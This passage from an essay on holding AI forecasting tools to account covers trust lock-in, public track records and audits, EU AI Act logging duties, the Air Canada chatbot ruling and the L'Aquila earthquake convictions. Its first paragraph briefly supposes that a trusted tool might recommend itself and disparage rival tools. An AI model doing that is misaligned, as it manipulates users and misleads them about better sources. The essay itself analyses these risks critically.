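Forethought also worries about trust lock-in, where a tool that wins trust early keeps it after better ones appear. Trust brings a tool more users, which leads other people to trust it too, and the tool might also recommend itself and disparage its rivals. Forethought is less worried about forecasting tools than about tools that judge misinformation, because good forecasters can build a public track record. That is true for questions that resolve within months, but for questions about 2040, the best-known tool could remain the most trusted for years even if others were better.

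Long records can further strengthen an incumbent's position, since even a better newcomer starts with no resolved claims. Auditors can help by giving every advisor the same new questions and reporting recent results separately. This needn't require a large budget. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but less money could focus on public evaluations and leave the expensive tools to others.

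### Who answers for a bad forecast

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring such records for some systems. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them log events automatically and to keep the logs for at least six months, but these duties don't apply yet. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so a donor's question about colds would normally fall outside the category. Companies could also delete the logs after six months, so the logs might not exist in 2040. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how models should express confidence, but don't commit either company to publishing a scored register.

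Unless the company has agreed to insure a claim, a user who loses money will usually have to show that someone was careless. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The error was easy to prove because the chatbot had misstated the airline's own policy, but someone who lost money on a 7% forecast would have to show that a careful provider wouldn't have given it. The register would be useful evidence for either side.

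The L'Aquila earthquake shows what can go wrong when courts judge forecasters after a disaster. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city, experts met there to assess the risk. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

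In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution had argued that the seven falsely reassured residents, though much of the world's press reported that they were punished for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014, an appeal court acquitted the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

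A register would have helped separate the two accusations. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a major earthquake that week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An expert who said 1 in 1,000 would have been right, even though the earthquake came. The statement that the tremors were releasing energy and so making people safer was already bad science before the earthquake, and seismologists could have corrected it before anyone died.

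The threat of prison also changes what later experts say. The day after the convictions, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the national commission that advises on such risks. Experts who stay in such jobs have a strong reason to warn about everything, since they are much less likely to be prosecuted for a false alarm than for a missed disaster. If they ordered an evacuation whenever the risk reached 1 in 1,000, about 999 of every 1,000 evacuations would be unnecessary, and residents would soon stop leaving.
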